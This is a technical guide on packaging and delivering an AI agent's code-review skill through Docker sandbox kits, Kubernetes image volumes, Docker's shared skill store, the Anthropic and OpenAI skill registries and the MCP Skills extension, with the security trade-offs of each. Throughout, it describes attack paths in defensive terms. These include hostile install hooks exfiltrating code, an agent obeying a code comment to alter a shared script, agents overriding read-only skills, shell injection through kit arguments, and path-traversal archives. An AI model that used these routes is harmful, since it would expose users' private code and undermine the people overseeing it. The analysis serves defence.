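Docker's *sbx-kits-contrib*, a collection of community kits, accepts only changes with verified commit signatures. The signatures help establish who wrote a kit, but users still have to read its install commands to find out what they do.

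### Declaring skills in code or in a cluster

OpenAI's Agents SDK runs the harness outside the sandbox and lets the developer make the declaration in the program that starts the agent. A manifest describes the files and folders that a new sandbox should contain, and a Skills capability adds skills from one of three sources:

- **A local folder.** The SDK copies all its skills into the sandbox at the start, which is the simplest choice for a small set.
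- **A lazily loaded folder.** The model first gets only an index of the skills, and the SDK copies a skill into the sandbox when the model asks for it. A large collection therefore doesn't slow every start, but the folder has to remain available during the run.
- **A Git repository with a ref.** The ref is the branch, tag or commit to fetch. The developer's machine doesn't need its own copy of the skills.

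Any of these would deliver all of review-pr, including the script, but not jq, which still has to come from the sandbox's image or a separate setup step. Docker's kit has the advantage here because its author can ship the skill and jq together.

kagent, a system for running agents on Kubernetes, fetches skills with an init container. Kubernetes is software that runs containers across many machines, and it groups containers that belong together into a pod. An init container has to finish successfully before the pod's main containers start. kagent's init container downloads the skills from Git or a registry, so they are in place before the agent looks for them. This avoids the timing problem of Docker's startup commands. If the download fails and the init container reports the error, the agent doesn't start, which is easier to notice than an agent that reviews code without the team's rules.

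The separate container also helps protect credentials, because an operator can give the init container the key for a private Git repository without giving it to the agent's container. Network access is harder to separate, because containers in a pod share one network address and Kubernetes applies network policies to the whole pod. If the policy lets the init container reach a Git server, the agent can usually reach it too.

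### What the installer itself can do

Docker's version 2 install commands run as root unless the author chooses another account. In Docker's standard images, this adds limited risk because the agent can already become root without a password, and the microVM still separates both the commands and the agent from the host. The risk is greater in an image like the one in Docker's workload tutorial, where the agent has no administrator rights, because a command in a kit can change system files that the agent can't.

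The commands also run before the user has seen the agent do anything. Since version 0.53.0, a kit's install hooks can read the project in clone mode. A hostile kit could therefore search the code during setup and send what it finds to any domain that the network rules allow. Docker Sandboxes keeps installation logs inside the sandbox, which would help diagnose an accidental failure, but a command running as root could presumably alter them.

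Some sandboxes need protections removed before an install command can work. OpenClaw, a program for running personal AI agents, has a setup command that runs once after it creates a container. OpenClaw's *setupCommand (one-time container setup)* lists the usual reasons this command fails. The container has no network by default, and installing packages also requires root access and a writable root file system. A user who changes these settings to install jq changes them for the agent's container. OpenClaw suggests a custom image as an alternative to the writable file system, and for jq that seems the better choice.

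In Docker's version 2 kits, too, a domain that the kit's author opens for an installation stays open afterwards. One of Docker's older examples installs a Python code checker and allows access to two domains of Python's public package index. The agent can then install any other package from the index, including a malicious one recommended in a web page or code comment.

Docker Agent opens domains automatically when an agent's configuration includes tools it has to install. It looks up each tool in a package registry and works out the smallest set of hosts the installer needs. If the lookup fails, it opens a broader fallback set so the run can continue. Docker Agent prints the list before launch, so a user who wants tight network rules can check it for the fallback warning.

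Docker passes a version 2 install command to a shell as one string, which is risky if the kit's author inserts values that the user supplies, such as a version number. If the author wrote `install-tool ${{ kit.args.version }}`, a value of `1.2; other-command` would run a second program. The author can prevent this with a pattern that accepts only digits and dots. The author can also write the install hook as a list of arguments, which Docker Sandboxes has passed to the program literally since version 0.53.0, so the semicolon would have no special meaning.

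kagent's developers removed a shell from a similar place. Its init container originally ran a shell script, and they replaced the script with a compiled program. A script that fetches skills has to put repository addresses, refs and folder names into commands, and one missing pair of quotation marks can turn part of a name into a command. A compiled program can hand each value to Git or to a library as a separate item. It can still make mistakes, for instance if it accepts a ref that begins with a hyphen and Git reads it as an option.

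The change alone is not evidence that anyone had attacked the script. How much it protects depends on who supplies the names. Someone who can edit the agent's whole configuration can already choose what the agent runs, so they gain little from hiding a command in a ref. The danger is greater on a platform where users can only pick a skill from a form, because without the change they could use the form to run commands in the init container, which may hold the key to a private repository.

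Unpacking a skill is risky even when every name is harmless. Skills from a registry arrive as archives, which store a path for each file. An entry with the path `../../.bashrc` could land outside the skill's folder and run the next time someone opens a shell. Docker Sandboxes rejects such paths and absolute paths in a version 2 kit's static files.

Symbolic links in an archive can put a file outside the skill's folder even when its name looks safe. For example, the first entry might create a link named `references` that points to the agent's settings folder, and the next might write `references/settings.json`, which would end up among the settings. To guard against this, an installer should refuse links that lead outside the skill's folder and check where each file will really go just before writing it. It should also limit the total unpacked size, since a small compressed archive can expand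 until it fills the disk.

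## Read-only volumes and shared skill stores

A volume is a directory from outside a container that appears at a path inside it. It can deliver review-pr without an install command or any change to the agent's image. Its files may be fixed or may keep changing. An image volume shows the contents of one image from a registry, while a shared store is an ordinary directory on the host that many sandboxes read.

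A skill can be mounted from a live folder on the user's machine or from a volume made from a published image. The agent sees a folder with a SKILL.md file in both cases, and the commands look alike. Open Data Hub mounts a host folder with `-v ./my-skills:/home/agent-ci/.config/opencode/skills:ro`. Red Hat's *OCI Skill Registry*, a project for packaging skills as images, mounts an image-based volume in an example with `-v hello-world-skill:/skills:ro`. Both are options for Podman, which runs containers much as Docker does, and `:ro` makes both mounts read-only.

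### How Kubernetes mounts an image

Kubernetes' *KEP-4639* (2024), an enhancement proposal, added image volumes to Kubernetes. They arrived as an experimental feature in version 1.31 and became stable in version 1.36. (The current version is 1.37, which Kubernetes (2026) released in August.) Before that, people who wanted to share files from an image usually put a shell in it and ran an init container that copied the files to a shared volume. An image volume needs neither the shell nor the copying. It works like this:

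1. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages pods on each machine, tells the container runtime to pull the image. It uses the same registry credentials as for the pod's other images.
2. The runtime unpacks the image's layers and merges them into one directory. If two layers contain the same file, the later layer's version replaces the earlier one.
3. The runtime mounts that directory read-only at the chosen path when it creates the container.

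The pull happens outside the pod, so the agent needs neither the registry password nor a network route to the registry. As with kagent's init container, a failed download keeps the agent from starting, and the pod's status shows the reason.

The container runtime has to support image volumes. Kubernetes (2025) left them off by default in the first beta because some runtimes didn't fully support them yet. On an unsupported runtime, the container usually fails with an unhelpful error that the host path is not set.

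### Packaging and mounting review-pr

Kubernetes accepts both ordinary images and OCI artifacts, which use a registry's image format to store other kinds of content. Which artifacts can be mounted depends on the runtime, but Kubernetes requires it to accept at least everything that works as a container image. Red Hat packages skills as ordinary images so that existing tools can pull, copy and inspect them. Stacklok's *Reusable agent skills across CLI and Registry* describes how the company's ToolHive program publishes skills as artifacts instead.

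An ordinary image for review-pr takes two lines:

```
FROM scratch
COPY review-pr /
```

This puts SKILL.md at the top of the image, so it will sit directly inside the mounted folder. Once the team has pushed the image, a pod can mount it by digest. The specification below adapts the one in Kubernetes' *Use an Image Volume With a Pod*, with `<digest>` standing for the 64-character hash:

```
apiVersion: v1
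kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: pr-reviewer
spec:
  containers:
  - name: agent
    image: registry.example.com/review-agent:1.0
    volumeMounts:
    - name: review-pr
      mountPath: /home/agent/.claude/skills/review-pr
  volumes:
  - name: review-pr
    image:
      reference: registry.example.com/skills/review-pr@sha256:<digest>
      pullPolicy: IfNotPresent
```

The mount path ends in `review-pr` because a skill's folder must have the same name as the skill. Mounting at `/home/agent/.claude/skills` instead would hide any other skills in that directory. If an image contains several skills in separate folders, the `subPath` field can select one. It must point to a folder, and the integration tests of containerd, a widely used container runtime, confirm that mounting a single file this way fails.

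On a Linux machine without Kubernetes, Podman can do the same:

```
podman run --rm -it \
  --mount type=image,source=registry.example.com/skills/review-pr@sha256:<digest>,destination=/home/agent/.claude/skills/review-pr \
  registry.example.com/review-agent:1.0
```

Red Hat's instructions pull the skill's image with `podman pull` before this step. On a Mac, Podman doesn't support `type=image`, so the user first creates a volume from the image and then mounts the volume:

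```
podman volume create --driver image \
  --opt image=registry.example.com/skills/review-pr@sha256:<digest> \
  review-pr-skill
podman run --rm -it \
  -v review-pr-skill:/home/agent/.claude/skills/review-pr:ro \
  registry.example.com/review-agent:1.0
```

Without `:ro`, the agent may be able to write to the volume. The option is easy to forget, and one of Red Hat's own examples, which mounts a document-summarising skill, leaves it out.

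### The volume doesn't install jq

These commands all deliver `check-changes.sh` but not jq. A kit can add a program to `/usr/local/bin` alongside the existing ones, but an image volume adds a whole directory, so mounting one there would hide the existing programs.

The simplest solution is to put jq in the agent's image. Alternatively, a pod could mount the jq project's image, from which review-kit copied the program, as a second image volume at `/opt/jq` and add that directory to PATH, the list of directories where a shell looks for programs. KEP-4639 describes this kind of use, in which a team keeps a few small base images and attaches programs to them as volumes. Mounting jq this way works only if the machine allows programs on the volume to run.

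### Running a script from the volume

When Kubernetes announced image volumes in 2024, they were read-only and `noexec`, a mount option that stops Linux from executing files on the volume. The developers dropped the `noexec` requirement in June 2025, but the documentation still described it that December, when bitoku (2025) proposed removing the outdated text. A reviewer pointed out that one of the affected pages was generated automatically from source code, so the correction might have to be made there instead. Older copies of the documentation still describe the restriction.

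On a current cluster, then, `./check-changes.sh` normally runs if the file has execute permission. Kubernetes' *KEP-5855* confirms that volumes aren't mounted with `noexec` by default and adds a field, `bindMountOptions`, that lets a pod's author request it. The field is experimental in version 1.37 and off by default. As of the proposal's last update, in September 2026, neither containerd nor CRI-O, the other main runtime, had released support for the field.

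The restriction is still worth understanding, since an older runtime may apply it and a security team may later turn it on. On a `noexec` volume, the two usual ways of starting a script give different results:

| Command | What Linux executes | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `./check-changes.sh` | The script, which is on the volume | "Permission denied" |
| `bash check-changes.sh` | bash, which is in the agent's image | The script runs |

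In the second case, bash reads the script as text, which `noexec` doesn't prevent. A script without execute permission produces the same error on any volume, so putting `bash scripts/check-changes.sh` in review-pr's SKILL.md avoids both problems. This doesn't help with jq, a compiled program that bash can't interpret. On a `noexec` volume, jq would fail until someone copied it to a volume that allows execution. A user can tell which problem they have by checking the file's permissions with `ls -l` and the mount's options in `/proc/self/mountinfo`.

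`noexec` is weak protection against a malicious skill, because the skill can include instructions for the agent to use bash. KEP-5855 addresses a different threat, in which an attacker who gets into a container with a read-only file system downloads a program to a writable volume and runs it there. Setting `noexec` on that volume prevents this. An image volume is already read-only, so an attacker can't put a new program on it.

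### Tags and pull policies

The pod specification above names a digest. Many people will write a tag such as `review-pr:1.0` instead, and what they get then depends partly on the pull policy:

| Policy | What the kubelet does when the pod starts | When the pod fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `Always` | Tries to pull the reference every time | The pull fails |
| `IfNotPresent` | Pulls only if the machine doesn't already have the reference | The machine lacks it and the pull fails |
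| `Never` | Uses only what is already on the machine | Any part is missing |

If the pod spec doesn't set a pull policy, Kubernetes uses `Always` for the tag `latest` and `IfNotPresent` for everything else. The kubelet pulls the image once per pod, not once per container. If the team moves the tag `1.0` to a corrected image, a running pod keeps the old files. Someone has to delete and recreate the pod to get the new ones.

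Even that may not be enough with `IfNotPresent`, because a machine that already has an image tagged `1.0` doesn't check whether the tag has moved. A machine that has never run the skill pulls the new image, so two pods with identical specifications can review code by different rules at the same time. An administrator can prevent this with AlwaysPullImages, a Kubernetes setting that forces the `Always` policy and also covers image volumes. Referencing the image by digest instead of by tag also avoids the problem.

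Skill publishers routinely move tags. Stacklok's registry moves its "latest" pointer whenever someone publishes a new version. Red Hat's `skillctl` changes a skill's tags as the skill passes through review. Version 1.0.0 is first tagged `1.0.0-draft`, then `1.0.0-testing`, and finally both `1.0.0` and `latest`. Retagging changes neither the skill's files nor the digest of the layer that contains them.

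The digest in a pod specification, however, is normally the hash of the image's manifest, a short file that lists the layers. `skillctl` records the review status in the manifest, so approving a skill should change the image's digest even though every file in the skill is identical. If a team tested review-pr by digest and the approved version has a different digest, the team can compare the layer digests to check that nobody altered the skill in between.

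Archiving removes the tag and leaves only the digest. Some registries eventually delete untagged images, so a team that pins an old version should keep a tag on it or store its own copy. If the registry deletes the image, the digest in the specification will still be correct, but a new machine won't be able to download the image.

### What the proposal says about security

KEP-4639 acknowledges that mounting images directly gives attackers new opportunities. It recommends security reviews and restricting access to trusted registries, and adds that read-only mode and "non-runnable content" reduce the risk. The point about non-runnable content is out of date, since the proposal no longer requires `noexec`. That setting would do little against a malicious skill anyway, because a SKILL.md file takes effect when a model reads it.

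The proposal rates path traversal, in which a crafted path or link leads outside the intended directory, as a high risk. It advises runtimes to reuse their existing code for safely merging image layers and resolving links. containerd's tests check that it rejects a `subPath` of `/etc`, one that climbs upwards with `etc/../../..`, and one that follows a symbolic link outside the selected path.

Image volumes can also get past admission webhooks, programs that check each new pod against a cluster's rules. Many companies use them to allow only images from their own registry. A webhook written before image volumes existed may check only the `image` field of each container, not the pod's volumes. Someone who can create pods could then mount a skill from any registry the machine can reach.

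KEP-4639 lists this as a compatibility risk, which seems too mild. A company that relies on such a rule has a security gap until it updates the webhook. The gap matters more for an agent than for most programs, because an agent may follow text in an unexpected folder that a web server would probably ignore.

Kubernetes also has a built-in mechanism for such rules, ValidatingAdmissionPolicy. This expression, applied to pods, would accept image volumes only from one part of the company's registry and only by digest:

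```
!has(object.spec.volumes) ||
object.spec.volumes.all(v, !has(v.image) ||
  (v.image.reference.startsWith("registry.example.com/skills/") &&
   v.image.reference.contains("@sha256:")))
```

The slash after the registry's name is needed. Without it, the rule would also accept an address such as `registry.example.com.attacker.net`.

### Docker's shared store

Docker's shared store outlasts any single sandbox, and only `sbx reset` clears it completely. Besides importing skills from the host, a user can install them from a Git repository:

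```
sbx skills add my-team/skills --skill review-pr
```

`sbx skills update` later fetches the newest version. This suits a developer who runs several sandboxes on one laptop and wants the same skills in all of them, because one command replaces a rebuilt image or a new kit. The user chooses between three modes when creating a sandbox:

- `readonly`, the default, lets the agent read the store's skills but not change them. Docker links each skill into the agent's skills directory.
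- `readwrite` mounts the store itself over that directory, so whatever the agent writes there goes into the store.
- `off` leaves the store out. A kit can still supply review-pr.

In the default mode, Docker Sandboxes creates the links when the sandbox starts. Changes to the store therefore reach a running sandbox at different times:

| Change on the host | When a running sandbox sees it |
| --- | --- |
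| Someone edits review-pr | Immediately, through the existing link |
| Someone adds a new skill | The next time the sandbox starts |
| Someone removes review-pr | Immediately, because the link no longer leads anywhere |

Removing a skill leaves a dead link until the next start. The harness may also still list the skill, because it read the name and description when the session began, but the model can no longer read the skill's files. `sbx skills rm` asks for confirmation before it removes a skill that a running agent may be using.

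Immediate edits are convenient for someone who is still writing a skill, but they can make an agent use two versions in one review. The agent loads `SKILL.md` when it starts the task and may not open `review-rules.md` until several minutes later. If a colleague updates the skill in between, the agent follows the old instructions with the new rules. If the update also renames `check-changes.sh`, the agent will look for a file that no longer exists, and nothing in the conversation will explain why. A pod with an image volume can't mix versions, because its files stay the same until someone recreates the pod.

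### From read-write to read-only

The store was originally writable. *Document shared agent skills* (dvdksn, 2026), a change to Docker's documentation for version 0.37.0 proposed in July 2026, described it as a "persistent, writable store". An automated reviewer flagged that the text with Docker's security diagram still listed only the project directory as shared read-write, although there were now two such directories.

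Docker warned at the time that any sandbox could modify a skill and that another could later load the changed instructions or run the changed scripts. The only alternative was to leave out the store with `--no-share-skills`. Docker later made the store read-only by default for sandboxes created with version 0.43.0, released between mid-August and early November.

The new default is clearly better, but it doesn't apply to existing sandboxes. Docker Sandboxes sets the mode when it creates a sandbox, and upgrading or changing `skills.defaultMode` later doesn't alter it. A sandbox created in August with the old default can still write to the store in December.

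This affects the developer's newer sandboxes too, because read-only access doesn't stop them from running a script that an older sandbox has changed. Suppose the agent in the August sandbox is working on an unfamiliar open-source project and follows an instruction in a code comment to add a line to `check-changes.sh` in the store. Another agent works on the company's private code in a sandbox created in November with read-only access. The next time that agent reviews a pull request, it runs the altered script, which has access to the private code and to any site the sandbox's network rules allow.

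Docker says that all sandboxes using the store share a trust boundary, and recommends `--skills=off` for any sandbox that should stay outside it. The altered script doesn't run on the host by itself, since the store is separate from the directories that agents on the host read. To close the gap, the developer has to save any work in the older sandboxes, then remove and recreate them. The developer should also check the skills already in the store, because recreating a sandbox doesn't undo edits its agent has already made.

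### Does read-only mean that the skill cannot change?

People often reason that a skill can't change because its mount is read-only. That follows only if four other things are true:

1. The agent really can't write through the mount.
2. Nobody else can write to the files behind it.
3. The next sandbox will receive the same files.
4. The harness will use the mounted skill and not another with the same name.

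The agent's own write access is the easiest to test. Trying to create a file in the folder is a better check than reading the pod's description or the documentation. In containerd's tests, an attempt to delete a file from an image volume fails with "Read-only file system". But in an example from OKD, the community edition of Red Hat's Kubernetes platform, the pod's description marks image volumes as `(rw)`, apparently because it repeats the pod's settings and not the state of the mount. Software can also fail to enforce the restriction, as in the Docker Sandboxes flaw that Lutra Security described.

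Writes by others are where the argument usually fails. A read-only mount restricts only those who reach the files through it. The table compares the four kinds of mount on this point and on what a later sandbox receives:

| Mount | Who can change the files during a session | What the next sandbox receives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Image volume named by digest | An administrator of the machine | The same files |
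| Image volume named by tag | An administrator of the machine | Possibly a newer image |
| Docker's store in read-only mode | The host's user and any read-write sandbox | The store's current contents |
| Host folder mounted with `:ro` | Anyone who can write to the folder | The folder's current contents |

A routine Git update can change Docker's skill store, even without an attack. `sbx skills add` takes a repository's name, so anyone who can push to that repository can affect the skills that the next `sbx skills update` delivers to every sandbox on the machine.

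A mount refers to a host folder by its path, so someone could also replace that folder with a link to a different one while the sandbox is stopped. Since version 0.54.0, Docker rejects a saved mount at startup if its source now leads to another directory, and the user has to remove the mount and add the intended directory again. This check does not detect edits to files inside the folder.

The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook, because an agent can get around a read-only skill without changing it. In Docker's default mode, the shared skills are read-only but the directory that holds the links is writable, so an agent could presumably replace the link to review-pr with its own folder. That would affect only its own sandbox. In a harness where a project's skills override personal ones, the agent could write a new review-pr into the repository without deleting anything. The harness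 would load that version instead of the mounted one, even if the mounted one came from an image volume named by digest.

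## Skills supplied by a hosted registry or over MCP

Anthropic and OpenAI run containers where their models can execute commands for a developer's product. The developer can't mount a folder from a laptop into these containers, so each company keeps a registry of skills. The developer uploads the review-pr skill once and includes its ID in later requests, and the company's software copies the files into the container.

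The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. An MCP server can send a skill's text to the harness when the model needs it, so the skill may never reach the sandbox's disk. This is enough for written instructions, but not for a script like `check-changes.sh`, which has to be in the sandbox to run there.

### Attaching review-pr in Anthropic's API

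An API accepts requests from a developer's own program. Anthropic's *Using Agent Skills with the API* has the developer upload the folder first, for example with the command `ant apply review-pr`. The skill gets one ID and each version gets another. This Python request attaches one version of review-pr:

```
review_pr = {
    "type": "custom",
    "skill_id": "<skill_id>",
    "version": "<version_id>",
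}

response = client.messages.create(
    messages=messages,
    container={"skills": [review_pr]},
    tools=[{"name": "code_execution", "type": "code_execution_20250825"}],
    max_tokens=4096,
    model="claude-opus-5-5",
)
```

The type `custom` means the developer's team uploaded the skill. Anthropic also supplies its own skills for PowerPoint, Excel, Word and PDF files. The task is in `messages`. Every request with a skill must enable the code execution tool, which runs commands in the container.

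Anthropic puts the skill's name and description in the system prompt, the text a model receives before the conversation, and copies the files to `/skills/review-pr/`. Docker's sandboxes use a different folder, so an instruction to run `/home/agent/.claude/skills/review-pr/scripts/check-changes.sh` would fail here. A path relative to the skill's folder should work in both places.

A request can include up to 20 skills, and each skill's files must total less than 30 MB before compression. The container has no network access, and the agent can't install packages in it. If the team has extended `check-changes.sh` to fetch the list of changed files from GitHub, that step will fail. The developer's program has to get the list instead, upload it through Anthropic's Files API and attach it to the request.

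The script also needs jq, which the agent can't add if Anthropic hasn't installed it in the container. The simplest fix is probably to rewrite the script in Python, which can read JSON without extra packages. The script then wouldn't need jq in any other sandbox that has Python, either.

The lack of network access is inconvenient for this script, but it also prevents a malicious script from sending its author the code under review. Anthropic's zero-data-retention agreements don't cover skills, so a team with such an agreement should check whether `review-rules.md` contains anything it wouldn't want Anthropic to store.

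### When a request names no version

The `version` line in the request is optional. Without it, Anthropic uses the newest version of the skill, so an upload by anyone in the workspace (the part of a company's account that shares a set of skills) immediately changes what a running product does. For example, if a colleague uploads an experimental `review-pr`, the service that reviews all the company's pull requests will use it from the next request on, even though nobody has changed or redeployed the service.

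OpenAI keeps two version pointers for each skill. According to OpenAI's *Skills*, `latest_version` points to the newest upload, but a request that doesn't specify a version uses `default_version`, which the team sets with a separate API call.

| Version in the request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | The newest upload | The version set as the default |
| `latest` | The newest upload | The newest upload |
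| An exact version | That version | That version |

OpenAI's rule is safer for a team that forgets to specify a version, because a colleague's upload has no effect until someone makes it the default. But changing the default affects every product that relies on it, so the team still has to control who holds an API key that can make the change.

Both companies also publish and maintain their own skills, such as Anthropic's `xlsx` and OpenAI's `openai-spreadsheets`. If a product uses the latest version of one of these skills, its behavior can change when the company updates the skill. Anthropic identifies versions of its own skills by date, and developers can pin these versions too.

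Pinning can also save money. Prompt caching lets Anthropic's service reuse its work on the unchanged start of a prompt, and the skills' descriptions are part of that start. If a colleague uploads a version with a new description, products that use `latest` lose the cached work.

A version ID protects a product from edits to a skill, but not from every mistake. Each Anthropic version is a complete snapshot, so someone who uploads `SKILL.md` and a corrected `review-rules.md` but forgets the `scripts` folder creates a version without `check-changes.sh`. Deleting a skill also deletes all its versions, including any that products have pinned. Anthropic's beta API refused to delete a skill that still had versions. The current API deletes the skill and its versions in a single call, and Anthropic advises developers who relied on the refusal to add their own check.

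OpenAI won't delete a skill's default version until the team has chosen another default, but deleting the whole skill still removes every version. A new version may be unavailable for a moment after the upload, so a program that attaches review-pr right after uploading it should first retrieve the new version, and retry if it gets a 404 ("not found") error.

### Stored skills, inline ZIPs and directories at OpenAI

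OpenAI's Responses API, its main interface for sending requests to models, can attach a stored skill to a hosted shell, a container where the model runs commands. The request for version 2 of review-pr looks like this:

```
{
  "input": "Use the review-pr skill to review these changes.",
  "model": "gpt-6-astra",
  "tools": [
    {
      "environment": {
        "skills": [
          {
            "version": "2",
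            "skill_id": "<skill_id>",
            "type": "skill_reference"
          }
        ],
        "type": "container_auto"
      },
      "type": "shell"
    }
  ]
}
```

The `input` line names the skill because otherwise the model decides whether to use it. OpenAI accepts ZIP uploads of up to 50 MB, with at most 500 files per version and 25 MB per uncompressed file. Its guide to skills warns developers to review any skill carefully before combining it with network access, because a malicious one could send data out, but the guide has no blanket ban on network access like Anthropic's.

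A developer can also leave the registry out and send the skill inside the request that creates the container:

```
{
  "name": "review-container",
  "skills": [
    {
      "type": "inline",
      "name": "review-pr",
      "description": "Reviews a pull request against the team's rules.",
      "source": {
        "type": "base64",
        "media_type": "application/zip",
        "data": "<the ZIP file in base64>"
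      }
    }
  ]
}
```

Base64 encodes binary data as text and makes the ZIP about a third larger, but nobody else's upload can affect the product. A team can build the ZIP from a Git commit, include it in the product's release and know that each container gets those files. The team has to keep its own record of versions because the request contains no version number. The request also repeats the name and description outside the ZIP, so someone who changes them in SKILL.md has to change them there as well.

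With OpenAI's Agents API, which runs longer agent sessions, the skill has to be in the sandbox already. The developer registers the folder above it as a "capability directory":

```
{
  "environment": {
    "type": "self_hosted",
    "workspace_directory": "/workspace",
    "capability_directories": ["/workspace/capabilities/engineering"]
  }
}
```

The harness searches that directory for SKILL.md files when the sandbox becomes available, so it would find the skill at `/workspace/capabilities/engineering/review-pr`. A session can register up to 32 directories. Each path must be absolute, contain no `..` and already exist in the sandbox. As an OpenAI example shows, a capability directory can also be the root folder of a plugin, which packages skills with additions such as MCP server connections.

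This request only specifies where the harness should look, so the developer still has to get review-pr into the sandbox by one of the earlier methods, such as an image or a volume.

The Responses API has a similar option called local shell mode, in which commands run on the developer's own machine and the request includes each skill's name, description and path. Local shell mode doesn't accept skills stored in OpenAI's registry, so a team that moves its reviews from OpenAI's containers to its own has to supply the skill as a folder instead of by ID.

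### Reading a skill from an MCP server

An MCP server, such as GitHub's, exposes tools, which are actions a model can request, and resources, which are data a harness can read. The people who run a server often know best how an agent should use its tools, but until recently MCP had no standard way for them to send that knowledge as a skill.

The main alternative was an `instructions` field, which a server returns when a harness connects. OpenAI's *Plugins* recommends putting the most important details in the field's first 512 characters. A few rules about tool-call order will fit there, but review-pr would not. A harness would also load the text at the start of each session, even if no one had asked for a review.

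The Model Context Protocol project merged its Skills extension on 13 September 2026, and the proposal behind it, SEP-2640, is now "Final". According to the Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, the extension's working group first considered making skills a new basic element of the protocol, like tools and resources. The group decided instead to treat a skill's files as ordinary resources, which MCP already had a method for reading.

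Arcade, a company that sells software for managing agents' connections to MCP servers, described the late draft shortly before the merge. A harness uses it in these steps:

1. The server declares that it supports `io.modelcontextprotocol/skills`.
2. The harness calls `skills/list` and gets each skill's address, its front matter and a manifest of its files.
3. The harness gives the model each skill's name and description.
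4. If the model chooses review-pr, the harness fetches its SKILL.md with `resources/read`.
5. The harness fetches other files with the same method, one call per file, as the task requires them.

Another method, `skills/get`, returns the entry for a single skill, so the harness can refresh it without requesting the full list. An entry for review-pr could look like this, in the format that OpenAI documents:

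```
{
  "uri": "skill://acme/review-pr/SKILL.md",
  "frontmatter": {
    "name": "review-pr",
    "description": "Reviews a pull request against the team's rules. Use when asked to review a PR.",
    "compatibility": "Requires jq"
  },
  "resources": [
    {
      "uri": "skill://acme/review-pr/SKILL.md",
      "digest": "sha256:<digest>"
    },
    {
      "uri": "skill://acme/review-pr/scripts/check-changes.sh",
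      "digest": "sha256:<digest>"
    },
    {
      "uri": "skill://acme/review-pr/references/review-rules.md",
      "digest": "sha256:<digest>"
    }
  ]
}
```

OpenAI requires the complete front matter, so the `compatibility` field reaches the harness separately from the instructions. The harness could use it to warn the user about jq before the review starts, but it doesn't have to. The late draft also gives the size of each file and limits a skill to 512 files and 16 MB. FastMCP, a Python framework for building MCP servers, applies the same limits.

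Fetching files one at a time is slow for a large collection. The working group considered archives but dropped them because unpacking one gives an attacker another opportunity to attack, as the crafted paths and links in kit archives did. For review-pr, it is reasonable to make three small requests to avoid that risk.

### What the digests prove

The harness can hash each file it receives and compare the result with the digest in the manifest. A match means the file is the one the server listed. This check helps prevent an agent from getting a mix of versions, which can happen with Docker's shared store when someone updates a skill during a task. A harness that keeps the original manifest would detect that the new `review-rules.md` doesn't match, and could then stop or fetch the new version of the whole skill.

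The digests don't protect against a server that an attacker controls, because the attacker can change `check-changes.sh` and list the new file's digest. To detect that, the harness or the user has to save the digests of a reviewed version and compare later versions with them. fast-agent, a program for running agents, saves skills to disk and refuses any file whose digest doesn't match.

A server can also generate a skill for each user and mark its files as dynamic instead of listing digests. A company could use this to send each team its own review rules from one address. Two developers comparing results would then need to check that they received the same rules, since the same address can return different ones.

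### Which products support the extension

MCP extensions are optional and off by default. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* requires both the client and the server to declare support for an extension before they use it. If a server offers review-pr through an extension that the harness doesn't support, the agent can still use the server's tools, but it won't know the skill exists. The user gets no error, just as when the discovery directory is empty.

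Most of the products below added support while the extension was still a draft, so a team should test that the versions it plans to use work together.

| Product | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| GitHub's MCP server | Serves skills |
| FastMCP and mcp-use | Let developers build servers that supply skills |
| Microsoft Agent Framework for .NET | Loads skills from a server on demand |
| fast-agent | Checks skills and saves them to disk |
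| OpenAI's plugins | Import a copy when a developer submits a plugin |

A server can fail silently in the same way as a harness. By default, mcp-use looks for a `skills` folder and continues if it is missing. Setting `skills: true` makes a missing folder an error, which is better for any server meant to supply review-pr.

Microsoft's *Discover Agent Skills from MCP servers in .NET* (2026) presents central updates as the main benefit. One team publishes a skill, and agents across the company use the new version without being redeployed. This also means that anyone who can change the server's files can change all those agents. An upload to Anthropic's registry has much the same effect when requests name no version.

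OpenAI, by contrast, copies the skills from a developer's MCP server into the draft of a plugin when the developer selects "Scan Tools" during submission. OpenAI's *Build skills* says that ChatGPT and Codex don't fetch the skills from the server afterwards. To correct a line in `review-rules.md`, the developer has to update the server, scan it again, review the result and submit a new version of the plugin.

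Arcade criticises this because live updates are what attract it to the extension. But a fixed copy seems a sensible default for a skill that tells an agent how to judge other people's code. The developer sees the new text before users get it, and a server compromised after the scan can't change the skill in a published plugin.

Besides checking the digests, the importer rejects unsafe file paths and requires the front matter in SKILL.md to match the list exactly, so a server can't advertise one description and supply another. If any skill fails a check, the scan still returns the server's tools but leaves the imported skills as they were. A developer who looks only at the tools could submit the old review-pr by mistake.

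OpenAI's limits for imports are stricter than the draft's. OpenAI accepts up to five skills per plugin and 100 files per skill. SKILL.md can be up to 256 KiB, each supporting file up to 1 MiB and the whole skill up to 5 MiB. review-pr is far below all of these, but the author of a skill with large templates would have to design for OpenAI's limits.

Even with full support, the model still has to choose the skill. According to Arcade, agents in the working group's early experiments often didn't use the skills available to them. A user who wants the team's rules applied should therefore name review-pr in the request.

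### Instructions in the agent's configuration

Docker Agent also lets a user write a skill's instructions directly in the file that defines the agent. The harness already reads that file, so the instructions need no discovery directory, mount or server. If the team keeps the file in Git, a single commit records both the agent and the skill.

This suits a short skill that only one agent uses. If a second agent needs the same rules, someone has to copy the text, and the two copies may end up different. The configuration holds only text, so `check-changes.sh` needs another way into the sandbox. If the script is only a few lines long, the author could put the commands in the instructions and let the model run them.

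### A served script still needs a disk

When a harness runs outside the sandbox and gets review-pr from an MCP server, `check-changes.sh` is still missing from the sandbox's disk, just as it is when the harness reads the skill from a laptop. There are three ways to solve this.

**The harness copies the script.** It fetches the skill's files, checks their digests, writes them to a folder in the sandbox and tells the model where the folder is. The lazily loaded folder in OpenAI's Agents SDK works similarly, but its files come from a local disk. The harness should reject any address that would put a file outside the skill's folder. It also has to decide whether to make the script executable, because the manifest gives each file's address, digest and size but not its permissions. An instruction to run `bash scripts/check-changes.sh` removes the need to decide, because that command works without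 execute permission.

**The model copies the script into the sandbox.** The harness can give the script as text to the model, which then runs a command to save it in the sandbox. This needs no new feature in the harness, but the model has to reproduce the script exactly. If it changes a line, even to fix an apparent mistake, the file that runs will no longer match the digest the harness checked. A long script also takes up context window space that the three-stage loading of skills was meant to save.

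**The script can run on the server.** The team can turn it into an MCP tool that takes a list of changed files and returns the ones that need a closer look. The team installs jq once on the server, and the sandbox needs neither the script nor jq. However, the server then receives the names of the changed files in every pull request. That may be fine if the team runs the server, but probably not if another company does.

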